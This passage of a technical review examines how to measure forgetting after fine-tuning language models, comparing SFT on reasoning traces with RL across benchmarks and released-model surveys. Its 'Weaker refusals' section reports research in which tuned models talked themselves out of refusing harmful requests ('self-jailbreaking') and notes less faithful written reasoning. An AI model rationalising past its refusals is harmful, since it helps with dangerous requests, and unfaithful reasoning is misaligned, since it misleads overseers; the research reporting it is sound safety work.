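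Testing many abilities also increases the chance of a false positive. At the usual 5% threshold, a suite with 52 measures, such as CapTrack, will show two or three significant changes on average even if tuning changed nothing. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, applies a stricter threshold to each comparison as the number of comparisons grows, and it also handles grouped questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired calculation to compare several tuned versions of one checkpoint together.

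Even careful margins of error may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### The noise floor

Random variation inflates both F and BT but largely cancels out of their difference, the net loss, because it changes about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each run. Across two runs, it will go from right to wrong 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4), even with no training in between.

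To measure how much of F is noise, the tester should run the untouched checkpoint twice with sampling on and count the flips as if the second run came from a tuned model. This count, the noise floor, is hard to guess in advance. Wang's statistical model of how success rates vary across questions implies that two runs of one model disagree on about p(1 − p) of the questions. At an accuracy p of 80%, that is 16%, or 80 flips in each direction on a test of 1,000. More than half of the 140 losses in the example could then be noise.

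But the floor can also be much lower. Harmon and colleagues found a corrected F of 1.3% and a corrected BT of 1.4% for INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that RL seems to have barely changed, since its gains on the mathematics it was trained for were negligible. Both figures are several times lower than Wang's formula would predict from noise alone. The 4% BT in the worked example also suggests a floor well below 8%.

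Suppose two runs of the checkpoint differ on 60 questions, 30 in each direction. Then about 110 of the 140 losses exceed the noise. The tester shouldn't also subtract the 20 chance flips, because lucky guesses already contribute to the difference between the two runs. The result also tests the guessing assumption. If the checkpoint guessed afresh in each run on all 267 questions it didn't know, guessing alone would produce about 50 flips in each direction. There were only 30, so the checkpoint must repeat some of its guesses from one run to the next.

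Tuning can change how consistent a model is, so the tuned model is worth running twice too. If it has become less consistent, it will flip more answers even if it hasn't lost any particular fact.

Even at temperature 0, where the floor looks close to zero, a tiny change can flip a question on which two answers were almost tied. If the probability of the right answer to a multiple-choice question fell from 51% to 49%, the question would count as completely forgotten. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, observed similar flips in models compressed to save memory. Accuracy stayed about the same because about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The software can also cause flips, so a compression study described in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) counts only the flips beyond those caused by changing the program that runs the model, restarting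 it or grouping the questions differently.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. In one of his examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The benefit can be greater when the two models are closely related, such as a tuned model and the checkpoint it started from. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using 500 programming tasks. Variation in the answers, which averaging can remove, produced a standard error about six times as large as the choice of tasks did.

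Sampling several answers to each question also better shows how much the model's accuracy on that question changed. A fall from nine right answers in ten to two in ten is a clear loss, while a fall from six to five could easily be chance. With only one answer per question, both may look like the same change from right to wrong.

Comparing several tuned models with a single run of the checkpoint causes another problem. If the checkpoint happens to guess well in that run, every tuned model appears to have forgotten the same facts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) found this effect when comparing several ways of running a model more efficiently. With one reference answer per prompt, half the variance in a method's scores was common to all the methods. Sampling the unmodified model twice and averaging the ratings reduced that share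 to 12%.

Published margins of error don't always account for both the variation between runs and the choice of questions. Harmon and colleagues give a standard deviation across repeated runs, such as 0.1 points for INTELLECT-2's F. This measures how much the result varies when the same models answer the same questions again. It can be tiny even where a different test of the same subject would give a noticeably different loss.

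### The Transferability Index

Some researchers combine gain and loss into a single number. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, use a Transferability Index to show how far training in mathematics helps or harms other abilities. For each test they calculate the relative change from the starting checkpoint, as CapTrack does. They average these changes over four mathematics tests and over four "non-reasoning" tests, which cover conversation about a passage, common sense about time, instruction following and the detection of false statements. Then they divide:

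index = 100 × (average relative change on non-reasoning tests) / (average relative change on mathematics tests)

A negative index is supposed to mean that better mathematics came with worse performance elsewhere. The sign is informative as long as mathematics improved, but the size can mislead badly, as it does for two of the paper's models. Both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and learned by SFT from a larger model's solutions, which the larger model wrote in its "thinking" mode for one and without it for the other. The changes below are calculated from the published scores.

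| Solutions used for SFT | Mathematics | Non-reasoning tests | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking | +157% | −65% | −41.2 |
| Without thinking | +18% | −45% | −250.2 |

The model that lost more has the index closer to zero. The other appears six times worse because the index divides the loss by the gain in mathematics, and that model gained very little. The index measures how much a model lost for each unit of gain, and training without thinking did worse on that measure. But the index gives the wrong ranking for which model lost more across the non-reasoning tests as a group.

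Dividing also gives misleading results when a model gets worse at mathematics. A model that lost 10% in mathematics and 20% elsewhere would have an index of +200, which looks like excellent transfer.

Relative change magnifies changes from low starting scores, so a single test can also dominate the average. The model that Huan and colleagues trained with RL has an index of +29.3, but this comes mainly from CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, where its score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Its average relative gain on the other three non-reasoning tests was about 8%, and without CoQA the index would be below 5. The answers to CoQA's questions are in the supplied text, so a score as low as 10% may mean that the base model answered in the wrong form. The mathematics average is also fragile, because half of it comes from two competitions with 30 problems each, on which the checkpoint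 scored 13.0% and 9.3%.

The noise also differs between tests, because Huan and colleagues averaged ten attempts at each competition problem but took a single answer at temperature 0 for CoQA, instruction following and false statements. The index is built from average scores, so it can't show how many individual answers a model lost. Reporting the gain and the loss separately, in percentage points and alongside F and BT, avoids the false ranking and adds only one line to a table.

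## Telling lost knowledge from knowledge the model fails to show

In the example above, the model lost 140 answers, about 110 more than noise would explain. The model may still know some or all of these 110 facts but have answered in a form the grader rejects, or done a different task from the one in the question. Five checks can narrow down the cause, and it makes sense to start with the ones that take the least effort because they are often enough to identify it.

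| Check | What it takes | If the score recovers | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the failures and regrade them | Saved answers | The grader missed correct answers | The answers are wrong or missing |
| Change the prompt | Another run of the test | The usual prompt no longer draws out the knowledge | Another prompt may still work |
| Sample many times | Dozens of runs | The model can still succeed, but less often | Its chance of success is very low, though perhaps not zero |
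| Retrain briefly on text it wrote before tuning | The weights and a short training run | The tuning made a shallow change | The change goes deeper, or the text was unsuitable |
| Look inside the model | The weights and specialist skills | The information is still there | The tester may have looked in the wrong place |

### Read the failures and regrade them

The OpenCodeReasoner models, in which Harmon and colleagues had measured heavy forgetting, were among the programming models that gave a number instead of a letter. If option C is 18 and the model writes "18", it has solved the problem, so the grader should accept the text of an option as well as its letter. Harmon and colleagues also extracted answers with a language model that had access to the correct answer, so it might find that answer in a response that never committed to it. A tester who uses such a grader should check some of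 its decisions by hand.

Scores near zero are especially suspect, because the model could have lost the ability or could have stopped giving its answers in the expected place. After medical tuning, one Qwen model in *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Some of the Qwen3-14B models that Huan and colleagues tuned on written solutions also scored close to zero on other tests.

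A grader can also be too lenient. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) examines a rule that accepts any response containing the correct letter. When the prompt didn't list the options, an unmodified model scored 0.87 under this rule. It scored 0.84 against a wrong letter, so the score barely depended on whether the letter was correct. Anyone who loosens a grader can run the same check in minutes by swapping in a wrong answer key.

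Reading a model's failed answers sometimes explains a low score that a better grader could not fix. In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-14B to judge whether a mathematics tutor had noticed a student's mistake, answering "Yes", "No" or "To some extent". The tuned model scored 0.72 with reasoning switched off, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.22 with reasoning switched on. In that mode it left its reasoning trace empty and then solved the student's problem instead of giving a label. The untuned model scored 0.52 with reasoning on, so tuning lowered the score in that mode by 0.30. The tuned model could still judge tutors, as its score with reasoning off shows. When the researchers added 1,000 synthetic examples to the training data, the score with reasoning on also reached 0.72.

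Another option is to grade only the responses that contain an answer in the requested form. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tuned several models to reason in Greek. Their Qwen model scored 83.3% on mathematics, against 92.9% for its starting checkpoint, but it left out the requested answer line on 18.2% of the problems. Among responses that included the line, the tuned model scored 95.8% and the starting checkpoint 96.0%. The gap on commonsense questions shrank less, from 6.6 points to 4.0.

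This filter may overstate the tuned model's score, because the model could be leaving out the line mostly on problems it finds hard. Comparing the two models only on problems where both gave the line is fairer, though this also removes some of the hard ones. The filtered score is best treated as an optimistic estimate and the unfiltered score as a pessimistic one.

Format problems don't rule out a real decline. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) reports both in a model with 7 billion weights that researchers tuned repeatedly on short textbook answers. The model's total probability on the four valid answer letters fell from 100% to between 85% and 91%. Its accuracy also fell, from 70.9% to 67.9% in the version the developers deployed. The decline even reached machine learning, the largest subject in the training data. Meanwhile, its open-ended answers became much more similar to the reference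 answers, so a tester who looked only at those answers would have seen an improvement.

### Change the prompt

A prompt rarely specifies a task completely, so a model has to infer what to do from the wording and layout. Harmon and colleagues summarise a 2024 paper in which Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan concluded that fine-tuning skews this inference but doesn't erase the underlying abilities. If they are right, a model tuned on mathematics might try to calculate the answer to a history question, yet answer correctly when the prompt makes the task clearer. Qwen3-14B's tendency to solve the student's problem looks like the same kind of mistake, though it is an odd case because the tuning data contained labels, not solutions.

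The tester should therefore try including a few worked examples, using the prompt style that suited the model before tuning, turning reasoning on and off, and changing the answer format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a loss of 3.0 points on commonsense questions in all 12 tuned models they compared, which looked like ordinary forgetting. When they asked the same questions in a more constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

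The starting checkpoint needs the same new prompts, since worked examples that raise both models' scores by six points explain none of the loss.

A tester can also use several prompts to grade how reliably a model recalls each fact. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses an existing method, SLiCK, which repeats each question with a different random set of worked examples before it each time. It labels a fact "highly known" if the model is always right and "unknown" if it is never right, with two grades in between. Running this test before and after tuning would separate facts that the model now recalls less reliably from those that no prompt in the set can retrieve. Any erased facts should be in the second group.

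### Sample many times

Suppose the starting checkpoint solves a certain problem in half of its attempts and the tuned model solves it in one attempt out of 20. A test with one attempt will usually count the problem as lost. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success on each. With p at 5% and k at 64, it is 96%, so pass@64 would almost certainly show that the tuned model can still solve the problem.

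If all 64 attempts at a question fail, the chance p that any one attempt succeeds is probably below about 4.6% (at 95% confidence), but it may not be zero. This check also needs questions that are hard to guess. Eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time, so pass@k is nearly useless for multiple-choice tests, and not much better for questions that ask for a continent or a decade.

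Convergence between two models' pass@k curves, which researchers often report, isn't by itself strong evidence that tuning did little damage. The curves of any two models that sometimes succeed on every problem will eventually meet at 100%. A more informative comparison lists the problems that the checkpoint solved regularly and the tuned model never solved.

### Retrain briefly and see what returns

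If a model has merely stopped using some knowledge, a little training may bring it back. The training text must not contain the missing answers, or the model could learn them again. For example, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) used several methods to erase a concept from small models, and after each one, training on that concept easily restored it. Such a recovery may show only that the model can still learn, unless it happens much faster than in a model that never knew the material.

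*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* avoids this problem by testing recovery on questions left out of the retraining. The model had learned to answer questions about 100,000 invented people, and its accuracy on them fell to about 10% within 150 steps of training on 20,000 new ones. The researchers then retrained it for one pass on half of the old questions, and its accuracy on the other half recovered almost completely. The retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions but didn't include the answers in the test half, so the weights must still have held them. The researchers call this "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task.

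There is also some evidence that models relearn an ability more slowly once it has degraded, as this check assumes. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small transformer on English and French, then trained it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but recovered it immediately if French was returned to the training data at that stage. After about step 100, when its internal handling of French had begun to break down, it relearned the language much less readily. Quick recovery therefore distinguishes a suppressed ability from a degraded one, at least in a small model trained by SFT.

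A tester can go further and use text unrelated to the failed questions, ideally text that the starting checkpoint wrote itself, such as its replies to everyday chat requests. If those replies restore the model's ability to do olympiad mathematics, they can hardly have taught it the mathematics.

### Training on another model's outputs

In 2026, researchers used this check to study what happens when a student model trains on a teacher model's replies to ordinary chat requests. They then gave each student 200 problems from each of MMLU, IFEval, MATH-500 (competition problems) and a collection of olympiad problems.

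Most students kept roughly their old scores on MMLU and IFEval, although with 200 questions a loss of five points could easily go unnoticed. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems, and scores fell most on the harder MATH-500 problems. The students answered MMLU questions with a single letter but had to write out long working for the mathematics, so the damage appeared where they had to reason at length, even though nobody had trained them on hard mathematics.

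A small number of chat replies that the student had written before the training usually restored its mathematical ability. The researchers attribute the loss to the training pushing students into an unfamiliar reasoning style. Qwen models, for example, normally lay out their working with mathematical notation and headings, but they stopped doing so after training on replies from Llama 3.1 8B. A model trained with RL to reason better has learned to do so in its own style, and it may reason badly in another.

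The researchers tested three other explanations:

- **The student copies a weaker teacher.** This can't be the whole story, because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also damaged Qwen students, and both are stronger than those students. Across the pairs of models, the trend predicted substantial damage even when teacher and student were equally able. But the trend depended heavily on the Llama models, which were poor at mathematics and tended to make harmful teachers.
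- **The teacher's text is too surprising.** How improbable the student found the text predicted the damage only weakly. Lists of three-digit numbers from the same teacher were more surprising than its chat replies and did much less harm.
- **The training scrambles the weights.** Scrambled weights should make a model worse everywhere. When the researchers tied the harmful training to one label in the prompt, the student did badly under that label and stayed competent under another.

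Other results support the style explanation more directly. When the researchers started a damaged Qwen student's answer with a passage from the undamaged version, its performance improved much faster than that of Llama models given the same kind of opening. So the passage did more than give away part of the solution. Qwen3 models trained on the teacher's replies with reasoning switched off also lost less when the researchers switched reasoning back on, presumably because the training did not include reasoning traces.

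Some results fit less well with the idea that the damage is shallow. The researchers mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, so shallow damage was perhaps to be expected. When they repeated some experiments with all the weights trainable, Qwen recovered completely, but Llama 3.3 70B stayed partly impaired after retraining on its own text and did badly under both labels. Trying to repair the damage with RL on olympiad problems didn't restore performance consistently. When a damaged Qwen student had up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, the gap with its undamaged version narrowed but never closed.

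A change of style isn't always harmful either. Student models trained on their own replies, rewritten in a pirate's voice, lost little except on IFEval, which penalises some features of that voice. Perhaps the rewritten replies kept Qwen's way of breaking problems down. If so, the order and kind of steps matter more than the wording, but the experiments didn't separate their effects.

The evidence that the damage is shallow is strong for the Qwen models but doubtful for Llama 70B. The evidence that style is the cause is weaker, because retraining on a model's own text restores its usual length and level of detail as well as its style. The result still matters for reasoning tuning, since developers often use SFT on traces from a stronger model, and a drop in mathematics or logic after such training may take little further training to reverse.

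Testing too early in training can also exaggerate a loss. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that training on reasoning traces could lower performance outside the training subject at first, but that performance then recovered and improved with more training. A drop at an early checkpoint is therefore worth rechecking at a later one before treating it as lasting.

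### What behavioural tests can't establish

If any of these checks recovers an answer without supplying it, the knowledge survived. But no number of failed checks proves that the knowledge is gone, because another prompt or more retraining might recover it. A tester can report that 40 facts didn't return under eight prompts, 64 samples and a short retraining run, but can't conclude from behaviour alone that the tuning erased them.

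*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) examined models after unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge, was supposed to have removed sensitive material. The researchers trained a small decoder on the internal states of each layer. The decoders recovered much of the material, including items held back from their training. The paper concludes that a model can fail every multiple-choice question on a subject while its internal states still contain the answers.

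Even if the score recovers fully, some facts may still be missing, so the recovered model needs the same question-by-question comparison as the tuned one.

### Look inside the model

The simplest internal check measures the probability the model assigns to a sentence stating the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) applies this check to a model that learned new facts one after another. For some facts, the model no longer answered any test question correctly. Where training had repeated a single statement of such a fact, that statement still kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned it. In about two-thirds of the wrong answers, the model gave the newest fact it had learned, so that fact seems to have interfered with the older one.

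A probe, like the decoders in the unlearning study, is a small network trained to extract a piece of information from a model's internal states. It needs a control because, with enough training, it can learn the information itself. If it does just as well on a model that never knew the facts, its success isn't evidence that the tuned model still holds them. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model can use the information.

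Luo and colleagues compared internal states directly. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar with several interchangeable expressions, then continued training with some of those expressions removed. The models soon stopped producing the removed expressions but still treated them as equivalent to the others when they appeared in the input. This equivalence broke down only after orders of magnitude more training.

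The two kinds of loss seem to have different causes. The behaviour disappears because the new data consistently pushes the model away from the removed expressions. This moves the weights in one direction, so the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. Understanding decays because random variation between training batches makes the weights wander, and that distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Halving the learning rate therefore roughly doubles the time before the behaviour disappears, but quadruples the time before understanding does. Luo and colleagues confirmed this pattern at three learning rates. They saw a similar separation in some cases when tuning small Qwen programming models on particular formatting habits, but they didn't study RL.

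Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on new facts until its recall of old ones collapsed. They suspected that this training had shifted the model's internal states in a common direction, towards the new answers, and that the shift was hiding the old facts. So they removed the strongest direction from the change that training had made to each weight matrix. The model could then recall most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

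When the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers, the old facts never recovered during training. A behavioural test would have shown a steady decline, but the edit still restored most of the old facts.

Edits of this sort are hard to interpret because undoing part of the training can put back knowledge the model had lost. *Spectral Unforgetting* compares several repairs that need no retraining, including averaging the tuned weights with the original ones. If averaging restores the knowledge, that is little evidence that the tuned model still held it, since the original weights supply it. The OLMo result is more convincing because one direction per matrix seems too little to store many separate facts. Also, once the model had learned some of the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the ordinary model had at the same level of new learning.

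These experiments mostly concern facts and languages. The closest evidence on reasoning tuning itself comes from *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper. It uses a crosscoder, a network that describes the internal states of two models with one common list of features, or recurring patterns. Some features are active in both models and others mainly in one. The researchers found that SFT on reasoning traces adapted shared features to reasoning and suppressed those specific to the base model.

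When they then prevented training from changing the shared features, the model didn't learn to reason, but it still learned when they protected the features specific to the base model. This suggests that the suppression of those base-model features, which they link to severe losses in general performance, is a side effect that better training could avoid.

A suppressed feature may still exist in the tuned model, and the label "base-only" is itself uncertain. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) points out that crosscoders don't identify model-specific features directly, so researchers pick them out afterwards with rules of thumb. A feature labeled base-only may therefore still be present, more weakly, in the tuned model.

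## Losses from imitating written reasoning

Published tests disagree about what a model loses when it trains on reasoning traces written by others. In one well-known experiment, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics traces seemed to ruin a model's ability to follow instructions, but a survey of released models found that most had forgotten little. These findings can largely be reconciled, because the two studies graded answers differently and tested different abilities.

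### One set of problems, two kinds of training

Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with RL. For SFT, the larger model Qwen3-32B wrote solutions with full reasoning traces, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. They trained the base model on these solutions for one and a half passes, or about 138 updates. For RL, the base model made 16 attempts at each problem and received a reward for each correct final answer, over 140 updates and with no KL penalty.

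| Test | Ability | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
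| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

SFT and RL improved performance in mathematics by similar amounts. But the SFT model's score fell by 27 points on IFEval and by 30 on MC-TACO, while the RL model's score rose on every test in the table.

SFT also changed the model's choice of words much more than RL did. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the RL model produced 14 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. The SFT model produced 158, including many hesitations such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Part of that gap is due to length, since the SFT model wrote thousands of tokens. But a second SFT model, trained on solutions written with Qwen3-32B's thinking mode off, also had a much higher KL divergence from the base model on IFEval than the RL model did (0.283 against 0.019).

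### What the near-zero scores mean

HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if a text contains false information. The model must reply "Yes" or "No", so random guessing would score about 50%. A model with poor judgement might score 45%, but a score of 2.3% is hard to explain unless most of the replies contained no answer the grader could read. The base model and the RL model also scored below 50%, so their results probably include many unreadable replies too.

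The appendix of the same paper has stronger evidence that the form of the answer matters. Huan and colleagues tested the released chat version of Qwen3-14B twice, with its thinking mode on and off:

| Test | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 42.9 | 90.5 |
| HaluEval | 5.5 | 70.7 |
| CoQA | 2.6 | 44.1 |

The weights are identical in both columns, so the low scores can't mean that the model lost these abilities. With thinking on, it scored almost the same on IFEval as the SFT model. The most likely explanation is that the grader treated the reasoning trace as part of the answer. The appendix lists the testing software and sampling settings but doesn't mention removing the trace.

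The base model's 10% on CoQA also looks like a problem of form, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a capable chat model, scored only 9.4% on the same test. One of the mathematics results is suspicious too, because the SFT model's score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 27.9% to 25.0% even though its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 13.0% to 52.0%.

Leftover traces don't explain all of the losses. The SFT model trained on solutions without thinking had no long traces to imitate, but it still scored only 41.4% on IFEval and 3.3% on HaluEval. It may have written out working before each answer, as the solutions in its training data did. The model trained on traces also failed in a way that no grader could fix. When asked for the resignation email, it spent more than 3,000 tokens going back and forth over whether to repeat the request first, and never wrote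 the email.

Ren and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how much of the 27-point loss was real. They trained the same base model with the same teacher for one pass on 20,480 mathematics problems, and removed the trace before grading instruction following. IFEval fell about 10 points, from 64.2% to 54.3%, while HaluEval rose from 54.7% to 76.0%. The two experiments used different problems and batch sizes, so the 10-point estimate is imprecise, but it is probably much closer to the real loss than 27 points.

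### The dip and the recovery

That one-pass run was the starting point for a challenge to a popular slogan, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which comes from a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues on synthetic tasks. Ren and colleagues suspected that researchers had often stopped SFT too early. They repeated the training with eight passes instead of one, using three random seeds, and tested the model along the way:

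| Updates | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Tokens per IFEval response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 3,700 |
| 20 | 35.6 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 40.8 | 28,300 |
| 80 | 58.2 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 71.5 | 8,900 |
| 160 | 61.7 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 72.8 | 6,900 |
| 640 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 74.2 | 3,800 |

The model looks badly damaged after 20 updates, but the response lengths in the last column suggest why. They average 28,300 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so a large share of the responses must have reached the limit or come close to it. The model had learned to keep reasoning before it learned to finish. On one geometry problem, a checkpoint from update 40 repeatedly recognised that it was stuck but used up its tokens without trying a simpler method. The final checkpoint made an arithmetic error on the same problem, caught it by solving the problem a second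 way, and gave the right answer.

Repetition seems to help more than new material at this stage. Ren and colleagues compared two runs of 640 small updates each, one that went through 2,500 problems eight times and one that went through 20,000 problems once. The model trained on the smaller set did better on IFEval (63.4% against 59.8%) and much better on GPQA-Diamond (59.9% against 46.8%). Training can also go on too long. With 16 passes and a high learning rate that was never lowered, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics.

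Not every model recovered fully. Granite 4.1 8B, a base model from IBM, improved from 7.8% to 43.8% in programming, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. InternLM2.5-20B improved on all the reasoning tests but lost 4 points on IFEval. Instruction following therefore seems harder to recover than reasoning in other subjects.

A return to the starting score may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because all these runs began from base models. Qwen3-14B's chat version scored 90.5% on IFEval with thinking off, so a developer who tuned that version and ended up at 68% would have lost about 22 points. Chat models may also get worse before they recover. *Through the Valley* (2025), as Ren and colleagues summarise it, found that training on a limited amount of trace data made instruction-tuned models write longer answers and do worse at mathematics,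 and that more data reversed the decline, especially in larger models.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL on the same problems, using GRPO, the algorithm Huan and colleagues had used. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests and about as well on instruction following. But this doesn't show that SFT is the better method, because Ren and colleagues' RL runs seem to have gone poorly. Their better run scored only 19.7% on the 2024 AIME, while Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with RL from the same base model and far fewer updates. The eight-pass results do show that SFT on good traces can improve a strong base model's reasoning in other subjects without a lasting loss in instruction following.

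### Forgetting in released models

Controlled experiments cover only a few models, but Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of released models, each pair consisting of a model before and after some kind of tuning. The table below shows some of the pairs in which the model was tuned on written reasoning or worked solutions. Forgetting and backward transfer are corrected for guessing, and the last column gives forgetting as a share of the maximum possible.

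| Tuned model | Training data | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO 32B | Small set | 2.6 | 6.2 | 3% |
| s1.1 32B | Small set | 3.9 | 6.2 | 5% |
| s1.1 7B | Small set | 7.7 | 9.1 | 12% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 6.0 | 10.0 | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 9.3 | 15.4 | 17% |
| OpenThinker2 32B | Large mixed set | 2.9 | 5.3 | 4% |
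| OpenThinker 7B | Large mixed set | 12.6 | 7.7 | 20% |
| OpenCodeReasoner 7B | Large set, code only | 17.7 | 6.7 | 28% |
| OpenMath2 8B | Large set, mathematics only | 28.8 | 4.2 | 53% |

Most of these models gained more answers than they lost. The exceptions are OpenThinker 7B and the two trained on a single subject.

The two R1-Distill models started from base models, and their losses were concentrated in what the paper calls "culture" and "knowledge". R1-Distill-Llama lost 29.0% of all answers in culture. These labels are misleading, because "culture" consists of one task about sports and one about recommending films, and "knowledge" includes counting objects and reading comprehension. The "liberal arts" category, which covers subjects such as history, law and geography, better measures lost factual knowledge. R1-Distill-Llama lost 9.4% there and R1-Distill-Qwen 32B lost 3.6%. Ordinary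 instruction tuning caused similar losses. Llama's official chat model, built from the same base, lost 25.3% in culture and 10.8% overall, compared with 9.3% overall for R1-Distill-Llama.

Total forgetting in the code-only models is 17.7% for the 7B model and 14.9% for the 14B model. Harmon and colleagues describe this forgetting as consistently high, but both totals fall in the range they define as moderate. A few categories exceed 20%. Some of the measured forgetting comes from the models answering with a number instead of a letter.

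OpenMath2 is the worst case in the survey. The paper lists it among models tuned from chat versions, but its ceilings exactly match those of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparison seems to have started from the base version. The worked examples in base models' prompts can exaggerate a loss. But R1-Distill-Llama started from the same base under the same rules and forgot only a third as much, so the prompts can't account for most of OpenMath2's loss.

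The model s1.1 32B appears in both surveys, with very different results. Huan and colleagues found that it scored 52.8% on IFEval, down from 79.1% for its starting checkpoint, and 50.8% on HaluEval, down from 77.5%. Harmon and colleagues found that it had forgotten only 3.9%. In most of their tests the model picks an option or works out a number, and none of the tests measures instruction following. They also told chat models exactly how to set out the final answer. A model could keep nearly all its knowledge on these tests and still handle an ordinary request badly. The low forgetting figures are good evidence about knowledge and reasoning, but they provide little evidence about other abilities.

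### Weaker refusals

Ren and colleagues gave their models 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored each final answer from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the model had complied with the request. To test whether the reasoning itself mattered, they trained a second model on the same mathematics problems and final solutions, with the reasoning removed.

| Qwen3-14B-Base | Harmful requests fulfilled | Responses with self-rationalisation |
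|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| After SFT without thinking | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| After SFT with thinking | 53.7% | 67.3% |

None of the training data concerned anything dangerous. A separate scoring model rated the second model's answers to everyday requests higher than those of the model trained with thinking, yet the second model fulfilled far fewer harmful requests. This makes it unlikely that the model trained with thinking fulfilled more harmful requests simply because tuning had made it better at writing complete answers. Harmful answers also became much more common in the other two models the researchers tried, Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B.

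Ren and colleagues think the traces teach the model to persist. Mathematics traces show a solver working around obstacles, and the tuned model may work around its own tendency to refuse in the same way. When given a harmful request, it often wrote in its reasoning that the request was dangerous, then that the purpose was educational, and then complied. Two 2025 papers, one by Yong and Bach and one by Mao and colleagues, had already called this behaviour "self-jailbreaking".

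Across checkpoints, the share of responses with such rationalising had a correlation of 0.98 with the share of harmful requests fulfilled. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the detector counts any response in which it finds more than two set phrases, and longer traces are more likely to qualify. The trace also may not reveal the real cause. In 2024, before long reasoning traces were common, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju found that fine-tuning on a specific task can make a model's written reasoning less faithful, meaning that it reflects less accurately how the model reached its answer. The finding that thinking weakens refusals is more secure than the explanation, because it comes from comparing responses with and without thinking, which doesn't depend on reading the traces.

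These were base models, which have had no safety training, so we can't tell from these results how much a carefully trained chat model would lose. Harmon and colleagues tested chat models on a category called "safety", and s1.1 7B gained slightly more correct answers in it than it lost. But that category consists of multiple-choice questions on ethics, truthfulness and safety, and a model can choose the right option and still help with a harmful request.

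### What predicts a large loss

The two worst results in the table of released models came from training only on code or only on mathematics. Harmon and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared reasoning models trained on narrow data with those trained on mixed data. They suggest that training on varied data makes the model keep using more of what it knows.

But training on a narrow subject isn't enough to cause a large loss. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, training on mathematics alone improved performance in programming and science. Even training on traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, raised Qwen3-14B's programming score from 37.5% to 43.8% and lowered its IFEval score by only 3 points. The traces contain a lot of trial and error and checking, which the model could apparently use in other tasks.

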